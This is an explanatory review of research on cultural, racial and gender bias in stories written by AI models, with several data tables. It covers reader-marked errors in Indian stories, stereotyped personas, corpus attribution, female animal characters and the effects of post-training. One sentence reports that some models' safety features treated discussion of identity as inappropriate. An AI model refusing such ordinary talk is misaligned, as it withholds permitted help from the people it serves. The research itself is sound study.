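For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 people through AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Each person read five stories of about 1,000 words set in the city, town or village they came from. Some stories were in English and the rest were in 13 Indian languages. All the readers were native speakers of the languages they read. For each error, the reader highlighted the phrase, chose a category and explained what was wrong.

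The readers marked 2,925 errors, or 5.42 per story. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more errors than those in English, and stories in nine lower-resourced languages, including Odia, Sindhi and Telugu, had about four times as many.

Most of that increase came from poor language, and the stories also had more logical errors. But cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the middle group and 0.4 in the lower-resourced languages. The researchers attribute this to the stories having fewer cultural items (words for foods, clothes, customs and the like). The median story in a lower-resourced language had 11 fewer than the median English one. However, the stories averaged about 69 items, so a drop of 11 seems too small to explain why inaccuracies halved.

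Readers may also have missed some cultural inaccuracies because the bad grammar distracted them. *JuICE* (2026), a similar study in four countries, suggests this explanation for its Bengali results. If readers did miss some, the figure of 0.4 is too low.

Stories set in places with under 100,000 people also had a median of one more error than stories set in cities of over a million. The difference is modest. In a random pair of stories, one from each group, the small-town story is 21 percentage points more likely to have more errors than to have fewer.

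Unlike the gap between languages, this gap does concern culture, because cultural inaccuracies and factual errors rose the most. The researchers suggest that models were trained on less text about small places. Readers may also notice more errors in stories about small towns, because someone from a small town can check nearly every detail of a story set there, which nobody could do for all of Mumbai. For example, one reader objected that Palasa, a small town in Andhra Pradesh, is too far from the coast for a story to describe it as lying between the fields and the sea.

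### What the 88% includes

A story counts towards the 88% if its reader marked anything at all. Readers were asked for "any and all comments" on anything that seemed weird or out of place, and were told that some of the categories weren't really errors. A story with a clumsy sentence in Odia therefore counts the same as a story with meat beside the Golden Temple.

Counting only cultural inaccuracies would give a lower figure. The English stories averaged 0.8 each, so if the inaccuracies were scattered at random, about 55% of those stories would have at least one (1 − e^−0.8 = 0.55). If they clustered in the worst stories, the share would be lower. However, this count is too strict, because clichés, oversimplifications and unlikely scenarios often concern culture too. Each of these was less common than cultural inaccuracy in the English stories, so the four categories together averaged between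 0.8 and 3.2 errors per story.

The prompts made errors more likely. Ten of the 12 involved a tradition, a ceremony, a cultural symbol or hero, or a conflict between young people and their elders, including one about a young person "torn between a traditional cultural value and their personal desire". The other two were about a visit to a market and an ordinary day. Stories about traditions contain more cultural details to get wrong, and a prompt that includes wise elders makes a cliché hard to avoid. Stories about everyday problems, such as a lost phone, would probably have had fewer errors.

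Each story also had only one reader (108 people read five stories each), so nobody checked whether a second reader agreed with the marks. Some of the marks are debatable. One reader objected to dosas, a kind of pancake, at lunch because people traditionally eat them for breakfast. Another thought that a teenager was unlikely to spend hours meditating.

Ochieng and colleagues had several people score each story from 0 to 100, so their results give some idea of how reliable one reader's score is. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between stories rather than between readers. A value of 1 means the readers agree perfectly.

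The figure was 0.81 for Hausa readers in Nigeria and 0.60 to 0.63 for Luo, Kikuyu and Xhosa readers. It was only 0.33 for Xichangana-speaking readers in Mozambique, partly because they disliked nearly all the stories, giving an average score of 24.5. One reader's overall verdict is therefore fairly reliable in some communities and much less so in others. These figures don't show how often readers would mark the same phrases.

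### How many errors would a human writer make?

Bhagat and colleagues didn't ask the readers to judge any stories written by people. Readers told to look for clichés and unlikely events would probably also mark some in a story by a novelist who grew up in Amritsar. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the 88% is due to the models.

*JuICE* is a partial substitute, because it includes a country that is well covered in models' training text. Its 44 readers reviewed 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. After a model corrected the grammar, two people from the country and two models checked each response for errors. An error counted only if every person who checked it agreed.

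| Responses about | Language | Errors per response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 4.4 |
| Bangladesh | English | 5.4 |
| Indonesia | English | 6.0 |
| South Korea | English | 6.7 |
| South Korea | Korean | 7.4 |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 8.2 |
| Bangladesh | Bengali | 11.6 |

Even responses about the United States averaged more than four errors, and those about Bangladesh had only 23% more when both were in English. Many of the errors in any such count therefore seem to be ones that careful readers would find in a model's writing about any country. The count for Bengali is high mostly because of language mistakes, which made up 60% of the errors people found there, even after the correction. Different people read each country's responses, so small differences between countries mean little.

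The errors that remain can be subtle. One story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another, set in Indonesia, used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but people there associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

### Avoiding errors by leaving the culture out

A model can make fewer errors by leaving out cultural details such as food, clothes and customs. Bhagat and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 to count the cultural items in each story and compared that number with the number of errors.

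| Model | Errors per story | Cultural items per story | Cultural items per sentence | Share of items wrong | How relatable readers found the stories (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
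| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama had the fewest errors per story, but also the fewest cultural items, and it got a larger share of them wrong than Gemini did. The researchers conclude that Llama tends to avoid errors by writing generic stories, while Qwen and Aya include more cultural items and get more of them wrong. Aya did worst even though its developer designed it to be multilingual and multicultural. Gemini did best, with the most cultural items and the smallest share of them wrong.

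Story length may explain Llama's result more simply. Llama used as many cultural items per sentence as Gemini, but its stories were about half as long, at roughly 22 sentences to Gemini's 41, so they had less room for both errors and cultural items. Gemma used the fewest items per sentence, so it is more likely to be the model that wrote generically, though its sentences may just have been shorter.

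The published shares of wrong cultural items are probably too high. Dividing Gemini's 3.9 errors by its 87.1 items gives the published 4.5%, and the same calculation comes within a percentage point of the published figure for every other model. The researchers therefore seem to have counted almost every error, including grammatical ones, as a wrong cultural item. The ranking of the models may still hold, but the 4.5% and 11.4% figures include errors that aren't cultural.

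Readers notice when their culture is missing from a story. A Xhosa reader in the African study described one story as something "anybody from any culture could narrate", and a Xichangana reader reported finding no cultural markers. But adding cultural details doesn't necessarily help. A Kikuyu name in an otherwise generic story felt "thrown in". Templated localization can look this way to someone from the culture.

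Ochieng and colleagues had readers mark phrases that fitted the community as well as phrases that didn't. The readers judged that 86% of the 9,386 marked phrases fitted. The prompts may have raised this share, since they gave 28 details about the main character, including province and religion.

Errors also explain little of why readers recognised their own lives in some stories and not in others. The rank correlation between a story's number of errors and its relatability rating was −0.27, so most of the difference in ratings must have come from something else.

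### A quiz made from the errors

A model that serves the wrong dish at a wedding in a story may lack the correct information, or may have it and not use it. To find out which, Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' comments into a quiz. One story placed a statue of Paona Brajabashi, a Manipuri war hero, at the Polo Ground. A reader explained that the statue is at the Khongjom War Memorial, and the researchers turned this comment into the question "Where is the statue of Paona Brajabashi located in Manipur?"

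A model drafted the questions, and 61 people checked and corrected them. The final quiz had 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. The six models averaged 76.9% correct answers in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. Gemini scored highest in both, with 86.3% and 74.1%.

The researchers also scored each model on only the questions that came from its own stories, because a model might do well on other models' errors and badly on its own. The averages hardly changed, at 76% in English and 60% in Indian languages, so models could often give the right answer about something they had got wrong in a story. But Gemini, the best model, fell from 86.3% to 78.0% in English on its own errors, so missing knowledge may explain more of the errors it still makes.

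Taken at face value, these scores mean that missing knowledge could explain about a quarter of the errors in English and two-fifths in Indian languages. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because some answers were easy to guess. In English, 43% of the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with 28% in Indian languages. This difference may also explain part of the 17-point gap between the two scores.

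Some questions didn't test cultural knowledge. One asked which of two sentences about *kolam*, a South Indian floor drawing, was a cliché. When two checkers reviewed the same question, they agreed only 82% of the time on whether its answer was correct. The study has no more direct check on the readers' original marks.

The quiz still supports the distinction between knowing about a culture and writing about it. A question directs the model to one fact, while a story requires it to choose hundreds of details unprompted. Sun and colleagues saw the same gap in their study of border communities. Only experiments on the models could show why they don't use this knowledge in their stories.

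### Who gets a plan

A bias can be spread across many stories that are each accurate, so marking errors can't reveal it. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) looked for such a bias by reading 96 stories themselves. Both are academics in South Africa, one white and one Black. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings, each with 12 different character names. In one, the character gets out of bed, and in the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family.

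Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships, the segregated districts that apartheid created, or on the edge of a city. They worried about money, were indebted to relatives who had made sacrifices, and hoped for something better. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets the way his grandmother taught him and touches a notebook full of goals that feel "impossibly big". Schalk, who has an Afrikaner name, has a timetable for thanking his teachers, registering early and joining the engineering society.

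The researchers also found that stories about women centred on feelings and relationships, while stories about men centred on projects and careers. Fathers said little and smelled of engine oil, while mothers cried and hugged people. In the stories about Black men, the father was often dead or absent.

None of this is an error as TALES defines the term. Many Black South Africans live in townships, and a reader from one might mark no errors in Mthokozisi's story. McKenna and Tshuma object to the pattern across the stories, which define Black characters by what they must overcome and white characters by where they are going in life. In the terms used for other stories, this is stereotyping, even though each character is sympathetic.

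The evidence for the racial pattern is weaker than the quotations make it seem. Mthokozisi's story appears to come from the opening about getting out of bed, and Schalk's from the one about the certificate. A school-leaver with a new certificate naturally thinks about next year. A fair comparison would give both men the same opening. The researchers also collected one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, and they didn't publish counts, so readers can't tell how many stories fit the pattern. All three clearly Afrikaner names belonged to men, which makes race hard to separate from gender.

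The pattern for gender has more support. Two of Grok's stories seem to share the certificate opening. In one, Schalk has won a full bursary to study engineering. In the other, Jean, whom Grok made a woman, gets a hug from her mother and wants to give free workshops on managing money. Two stories are weak evidence, but Muthukumarana and colleagues found the same tendency in tens of thousands of bedtime stories for sons and daughters.

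The names included the researchers' own, which led to an unplanned comparison. ChatGPT put "Sioux McKenna" in an apartment overlooking Central Park in New York, but when McKenna tried again from her own account, the character became a researcher in the South African town of Makhanda, drinking rooibos tea. ChatGPT set the story in America by default for an English-sounding name, and a little personal information changed that. Tests without an account may therefore not reflect what regular users get.

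Devinney, Björklund and Björklund had read their Swedish and English narratives in a similar way in 2024. They also found that the safety features of some models treated talk about identity as inappropriate. Those results come from an earlier generation of models and varied by model and language.

### Invented people compared with real ones

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model writing on a related task, in which models write first-person descriptions of invented people, called personas. The researchers asked 126 people in the United States six questions about their lives, such as what they did on an average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each person. The researchers gave the models four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, job, nationality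 and relationship status, which produced 1,512 personas (126 people × 3 models × 4 levels of detail).

The researchers looked for the words that most distinguished each group from White personas or participants. For Hispanic personas, these included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "roots"; for Asian personas, "heritage", "immigrant" and "kimchi"; and for Black personas, "resilience", "jazz" and "Atlanta". Real people's distinctive words were mostly more ordinary, such as "career", "friendly" and "learning", but the Asian participants' list also included stereotypical words such as "math" and "anime".

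The personas also combined these references. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman who talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real woman might mention one or two of these, but people generally didn't mention all of them. They talked about their work, children, volunteering and health.

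These texts are so flattering that a check for insults would find little wrong with them. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", because praising someone's resilience still makes hardship the most important thing about them.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the prompts told the models what race to be, while the survey questions didn't mention race. A person asked to describe herself *as a Black woman* might also say more about being Black. But the mention of race can't by itself explain the difference between groups, because the prompts for White personas mentioned race too, and those personas' distinctive words included "hiking", "town" and "husband".

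The personas were also less varied than the people, especially for minorities. The researchers measured how much the meaning of the answers differed within each group. When the models knew only a person's race, White personas scored 1.68, Asian ones 1.11 and American Indian or Alaska Native ones 1.10. The people in these groups all scored between 1.85 and 1.92. (The published formula can't produce averages much above 1 for groups of this size, so the scores may be doubled, and only their order is informative.)

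Some loss of variety is inevitable, because real people's lives differ and the models received the same brief description repeatedly. But the White personas came from equally brief descriptions and varied much more.

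## Tests of the cause: from training text to story

A model can describe a culture more specifically when its training corpus contains more text about that culture, but the proportions in its output don't simply match those in the corpus. After instruction tuning, open models' answers to cultural questions usually became more concentrated on a few countries, above all Japan and the United States. In stories about talking animals, six recent models chose male characters 19 times as often as female ones, a much wider gap than in popular children's books. Most of this evidence comes from comparing existing models, which is a weaker test than changing the training text and seeing how the stories change.

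### Tracing words back to the corpus

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of individual words. They used OLMo-7B, an early predecessor of Olmo 3 with a searchable training corpus. The model was trained only to predict text, so post-training can't have affected the results.

The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about people from 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and similar ones about the neighbour's clothes. The completions contained 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments.

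For each of these words, they searched the corpus for documents that linked it to a culture. A document counted if the word and the culture appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model could read at once, and if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. Documents that mentioned the culture somewhat less often counted only if the two appeared within two sentences of each other. The researchers then calculated a score:

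contribution score = documents linking the word to the culture ÷ all documents containing the word

In an invented example, if "miso soup" appeared in 10,000 documents and 4,000 of them linked it to Japan, Japan's score would be 0.4. The researchers called a word memorised for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average across all the cultures the model had given the word to. They used a simpler rule for words given to five or fewer cultures.

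| Where the answer came from | Example | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model gave to at least half of all cultures | Chicken, jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Memorised for another culture | A kimono for a Korean neighbour | 11% | 4% |
| A general term derived from a memorised word | "Robe", from "kimono" | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Memorised for that culture | Miso soup for a Japanese neighbour | 4.1% | 0.8% |

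The more documents mentioned a culture, the more words the model had memorised for it, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Memorised dishes made up 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. The model had memorised no garments for 65 of the 110 cultures. Cultures with more text also supplied more of the words that the model wrongly assigned to other cultures.

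The method itself produces part of this correlation. The score counts documents without adjusting for how often the corpus mentions each culture, so a dish that two countries share tends to be assigned to the one with more text. The researchers list biryani as memorised for India and treat it as borrowed when the model gives it to a Pakistani neighbour, though Pakistanis eat it too.

The high share of generic answers isn't necessarily a fault either. A Japanese neighbour probably is wearing jeans, although Li and colleagues call such answers undesirable because they are uninformative. A model that put every Japanese neighbour in a kimono would score better on this measure, even though its stories would be worse.

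### Names that are also ordinary words

A corpus can put a culture at a disadvantage in ways other than scarcity. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) compares how models handle Arab and Western names for people, places, foods and other things, in both Arabic and English. In one test, the model had to pick out the name from a short text. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6% of Western place names but only 80.7% of Arab ones. With the same texts in English, the figures were 99.9% and 98.6%.

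The researchers trace much of the gap to words with two meanings. The name of the dish *makloube* is also the Arabic adjective for "flipped", whereas "lasagna" written in Arabic letters means only the dish. Even the largest models identified barely 70% of the common Arab place names that are also ordinary words, while most models identified nearly 90% of the others.

Models had more trouble with Arab names that appeared more than a million times in a large web corpus than with those that appeared 1,000 to 100,000 times. The researchers used a public corpus as a stand-in because the models' own are private. The counts include every use of a word, so a town whose name also means "proposed" has a high count even though most of the text is about proposals. The result therefore doesn't mean that too much text about Arab culture is harmful.

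These are mostly tests of reading. Another of the study's tests, which is closer to writing, measured how often a model gave a Western name a higher probability than an Arab one in a sentence where only the Arab name fits. Models nearly always did this more often in Arabic than in English. Double meanings may therefore be one reason why asking for a story in a community's own language doesn't reliably improve it.

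### Talking animals

The best comparison between people's stories and models' stories concerns gender, not culture. *Animal characters* (Walsh, 2025) reports that male animals were twice as common as female ones in about 300 popular English picture books. For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and arrives. They collected 23,800 stories, using seven animals, four destinations and several temperature settings, and used software to identify the pronouns for the animal. The animal was male in 9,673 stories and female in 513, a ratio of 19 to 1. In the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name.

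The Pudding (2025), the data journalism site that published the count, chose the picture books for their popularity on the book site Goodreads. They aren't the training corpus of any of these models, so the jump from 2:1 to 19:1 can't show by itself that models exaggerate what they learned.

A survey provides a better baseline. Before the model study, Walsh and The Pudding had 1,327 readers complete almost the same story. Of these readers, 39.8% made the animal male and 13.4% female, a ratio of 3 to 1, so people also exceeded the ratio in the books. The survey's animals all went to a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, where 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% female, or 11 to 1. However, readers of a data journalism site may not be typical of people who write stories.

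| Who completed the story | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun | Males per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (river only) | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 3 |
| Olmo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 37 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 130 |

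UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) quotes Walsh's hypothesis that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias and have nearly erased female animals as a result. The averages across the six models fit this hypothesis. Male animals made up 40.6% of the total, almost the same share as in the survey, while female animals were 11 percentage points less common and neutral ones 10 points more common.

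Avoiding gender can't be the whole explanation, because the individual models fit it less well. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used neutral language less than people did and still wrote hardly any female animals. Olmo 3 used neutral language the most and came closest to people's ratio of female to male animals.

The difference between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 suggests that something OpenAI changed made male animals more common. Finkley and colleagues suspect post-training, but they can't rule out changes to the corpus or the model's design.

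### How a majority could take nearly everything

Something that has only a modest majority in the training text might appear in nearly all of the output. Seth and colleagues suggested something like this to explain why almost all of GPT-4 Turbo's Indian families were Hindu. Two calculations illustrate how this could happen. Both use an invented corpus in which 70% of wedding scenes take place in a chapel, and neither describes a real model.

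The first calculation concerns temperature, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), rescaled. At T = 0.7, the chapel's share becomes:

0.7^(1/0.7) ÷ (0.7^(1/0.7) + 0.3^(1/0.7)) = 0.601 ÷ (0.601 + 0.179) = 0.77

The split goes from 70/30 to 77/23, which is a fairly small change.

The second concerns preference alignment. A common method is to train a separate model to predict which responses raters will prefer. Its score is called the reward. Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If this training reached its mathematical optimum, the result would be:

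new probability = p × exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled to add up to one

Suppose a chapel wedding earns 0.5 more reward than any other kind, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a chapel wedding by exp(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 148. The odds rise from 7:3 to about 346:1, so 99.7% of the weddings take place in a chapel. Yet the raters' preference is mild, since in the usual statistical model of such choices, a reward gap of 0.5 means that they pick the chapel story 62% of the time.

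| Stage | Chapel | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Invented corpus | 70% | 30% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| Preference alignment, if raters mildly prefer chapels | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Preference alignment, if raters mildly prefer other weddings | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The last row shows that the original majority matters very little in this calculation, because whichever option raters prefer ends up with nearly the whole share. The majority option in the text keeps its lead only if raters tend to prefer what is already common there.

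Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, would have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that the bias appears even among equally correct responses. If the reward contains a term α × ln p for this preference, the formula becomes p^(1 + α/β), which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α = 0.44 and β = 0.1, a 70% majority would grow to about 99%. But actual training usually stops short of the optimum, and raters care about many things besides familiarity.

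The animal stories suggest that preference alignment is a more plausible mechanism than temperature. Temperature alone would turn a 2 to 1 ratio into 19 to 1 only if T were about 0.24, but Finkley and colleagues used temperatures from 0.5 to 1.25 and found little difference between them. With preference alignment, a slight preference among raters would be enough. If β were 0.1, a reward gap of 0.25 would turn people's 3 to 1 ratio into GPT-5.1's 36 to 1, and raters with that preference would choose the male version only 56% of the time. Whether OpenAI's raters had any such preference is unknown.

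*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the idea that post-training reduces variety. It found that instruction-tuned models can state the proportions of different answers but fail to give answers in those proportions, and it traces the failure to post-training. For example, a model could say that 30% of weddings happen outside a chapel and still set every wedding it writes in a chapel. The quiz based on errors in Indian stories showed a similar gap between what models know and what they write.

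### Japan, the United States and the word "Western"

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. The questions covered topics such as family values, traditional dances and everyday food. The researchers named no place in the questions and instructed the models to choose one. They used another model to record which countries each answer mentioned, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

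Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among the other countries, Japan was mentioned most often (13,261 times), followed by the United States (9,518). Japan led in five models, the United States led in two, and they tied in one.

The totals slightly exaggerate Japan's lead because mentions of the United States don't count when the question is in English. In the 22 languages where both countries are foreign, each led in 11. Still, Japan got 2,893 mentions in English, nearly as many as all the countries where English is official put together (about 3,270).

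To find out when this preference arises, the researchers compared eight open models before and after post-training, in English only. These were older Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, not the eight in the main test. The researchers scored how evenly the answers were spread over countries, with 1 meaning perfectly even. The score fell after post-training in seven of the eight models. In the smaller Llama, it fell from 0.78 to 0.66. Mentions of Japan and the United States rose sharply, while most other countries were mentioned less often.

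The drop may be less consistent than it looks. The usual formula for scores like this divides by the highest value possible for the number of countries mentioned, so mentioning more countries can by itself lower the score. Six of the eight models mentioned more countries after post-training. If this score uses that formula, then without the division it drops in six pairs and rises in both Gemma pairs.

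The Olmo family allows a closer look, because its developers also release the version that comes between instruction tuning and the later stages.

| Model | Plain predictor | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In all four models, the largest drop came with instruction tuning, before raters' preferences could have any effect, so the formula with reward and β can't be the main explanation for these models. The example answers used in instruction tuning are a more likely cause, and a small set of examples may also explain the lighthouse keepers.

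But the untuned models got a sentence to complete, while the tuned models got a question, so part of the drop may come from the prompt wording, as in *Narrative Flattening*.

*Location Not Found* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more likely to give answers that fit the United States when a question named no place. Tuning also tended to make models treat countries that share a language more evenly.

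Japan's position complicates the common claim that models have a "Western" bias. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, ten models' answers to survey questions leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. "Rich countries" would describe these four better than "Western", but it doesn't fit the study by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, where India and China came next after Japan and the United States. Naous and Xu define Western culture as that of Europe and North America. Under that definition, a study that sorted answers only into Western and non-Western would count every answer about Japan as a sign of diversity, even if no answers were about Laos or Ghana.

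The preference for Japan also depends on the test. *DiSCo* (2026) had six models choose among answers from 12 cultures without naming any of the cultures in the question. The models chose answers from the United Kingdom or the United States about 35% of the time, twice as often as under an even split. None of these tests involved writing a story, and models may well favor different countries in a wedding story than in an answer about food.

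### Changing the prompt or the training

The prompt is the easiest thing for researchers to change. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo for batches of 24 very short stories about people in each of 25 groups of occupations. They counted the characters' genders and ethnicities, showed each model its counts and asked it to explain them. Then they put the explanation into a new prompt that also asked for equal and balanced proportions. Representation improved by 2% to 20%.

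The models' explanations aren't good evidence of the cause. For managers, Claude's explanation was that White and Asian managers are prevalent in Western media and in its training data. Llama's was that it might have been correcting a historical imbalance, and GPT-4's was that it had deliberately tried to be diverse. A model can't check these explanations against its training corpus, and Dimgba and colleagues treat them as text that may reveal patterns, not as reports of how the model works.

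It is also unclear how much the explanations helped. The simpler prompt used for comparison asked for an equal and balanced mix of ethnicities and genders. The prompt with the explanation also asked for balanced genders *within each ethnicity*, which may account for some of the improvement.

The experiment shows that the models could write about the missing groups when asked, so those groups weren't absent from the first batch because of a complete lack of training text. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for "another" story had also changed the mix of castes, though it added few Muslims. But correcting a skew with a prompt doesn't show whether the corpus or post-training caused it.

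A direct test of the cause would train two copies of a model on corpora that differ only in one respect, such as the share of weddings that are Muslim. Researchers would give both copies the same post-training and count the Muslim and other weddings in their stories before and after it. If a small difference between the corpora became a large one in the stories, the researchers could tell whether it grew before or during post-training.

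Some experiments have tested parts of this process without counting characters in stories. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that a model's output can start out less varied or more varied than a target set of text, and that further training on examples can bring it closer to the target in both cases. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's output, and better-chosen examples might widen it.

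*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) tested what happens when a model learns repeatedly from its own output and a biased filter chooses what to keep. The researchers used simple statistical distributions, not language, with a large group and a small one. When the filtered output replaced the old data in each round, the small group disappeared in runs with 100 or 300 samples and almost disappeared in runs with 500. When they added the output to the old data instead, the small group still shrank, but less. Developers who train on text written by other models could cause a similar loss if their quality filters favour the most typical stories. Keeping the original human text should slow that loss.

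## Limits that the measurements share

The same 100 stories can underrepresent a group or represent it fairly, depending on the population researchers compare them with. The measurements also treat a country as a culture, and their results depend on the wording of the prompts and on the language models that many researchers use to read the stories. These models identify a character's gender well, but their judgments of whether a story suits a culture often differ from people's. Scores on short bias tests have been poor predictors of bias in the stories models write. Few of the main studies tested a model released in 2026.

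### Fourteen Muslim weddings in a hundred

Suppose a model writes 100 wedding stories set in Uttar Pradesh, and 14 of them are about Muslim couples. In India's 2011 census, Muslims were 14.2% of the country's population and 19.3% of the state's. Muslims are about a quarter of the world's population.

| Reference population | Muslim share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| India | 14.2% | 14 ÷ 14.2 = 0.99 |
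| Uttar Pradesh | 19.3% | 14 ÷ 19.3 = 0.73 |
| World | About 25% | 14 ÷ 25 = 0.56 |

The share of Muslim weddings seems right when compared with India's population, but almost half seem to be missing when the comparison is with the world's. The state's population is the best one to compare with here because the prompt named the state. If a prompt instead named the state's Rampur district, where about half of the people are Muslim, 14 Muslim weddings in 100 stories would give a ratio of about 0.28.

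A hundred stories are also too few to show whether the model underrepresents Muslims. The 95% confidence interval for 14 in 100 runs from about 8% to 22%, so the ratio for Uttar Pradesh could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. If the model wrote 1,000 stories and 140 were about Muslims, the range would narrow to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would clearly show a shortfall.

Researchers disagree about whether fiction should match a census. The practical argument for it is that census figures are public and nobody can adjust them to get a preferred result. One objection is that a model that matches society also reproduces its inequalities. Le Jeune and colleagues report that most raters thought 26 of the 50 associations that British raters found most harmful in *StereoTales* were also common in real life, including the link between women and administrative jobs. If the raters are right about how common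 these associations are, a model that followed the statistics would keep writing them.

Equal numbers are another possible standard. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) includes a measure that treats an equal split between men and women as ideal for every occupation. This standard works less well for religion. With the six religious categories in *StereoTales*, equal shares would mean about 17 Buddhist weddings in every 100 wedding stories about Uttar Pradesh, where about one person in a thousand is Buddhist.

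Muthukumarana and colleagues propose a standard that needs no population figures. If a prompt says nothing about a child's interests, then changing "daughter" to "son" shouldn't systematically restrict what the characters can do. For weddings, this standard would test whether Muslim and Hindu brides lead equally varied lives in the stories, but not whether there are enough Muslim brides.

Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure requires someone to write and defend a better alternative text, which isn't practical for thousands of stories. A population figure is therefore still the most useful standard for measuring omission, as long as researchers show how the result changes when they use a different population.

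### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

Many of the comparisons between cultures use nationality as a proxy for culture. In TALES, Bhagat and colleagues criticise the common division into Western and non-Western cultures because it treats everyone outside the West as one group. Naming a country can likewise treat everyone in it as one group. For example, an English prompt for "an Indian story" doesn't reflect that over 60% of Indians live in rural areas, or that half of India's internet users prefer to go online in an Indian language.

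A model's national average can rise when it stops writing about a minority. For example, a hypothetical model gets the customs right in 95% of its stories about Hindu weddings but only 50% of those about Muslim weddings. If 14% of the stories are about Muslims and the rest are about Hindus, its overall score is 0.86 × 95% + 0.14 × 50% = 88.7%. If it stops writing about Muslims, its score rises to 95%.

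Cultures also extend across borders, so results from different countries aren't independent evidence. Le Jeune and colleagues compared the harmful associations that appeared in each language. French, Italian and Dutch had many in common. Spanish and Portuguese also overlapped, probably because stories in both languages tended to have Latin American characters, but the overlap was weaker. This comparison was between languages rather than nationalities, but it suggests that a result found in both France and Italy may not be two fully independent findings.

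There is still a good case for using nationality, because models recognise the names of countries, governments publish statistics about them, and a full list of countries leaves out fewer people than a researcher's own selection of cultures. Nationality is also adequate for some conclusions. Muthukumarana and colleagues found more agency words in stories for sons under all 35 country cues, which is good evidence that the pattern is widespread. Readers can learn little about any one culture from the same data because, as the researchers point out, they show how models respond to a country's name rather than what its people are like.

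Bhagat and colleagues cite surveys that catalogue the proxies researchers use for culture, such as language, geography and values, but argue that these catalogues don't define good representation for a particular use, such as storytelling. They recommend asking members of a community what they consider an error before measuring anything, and combining close reading with counts.

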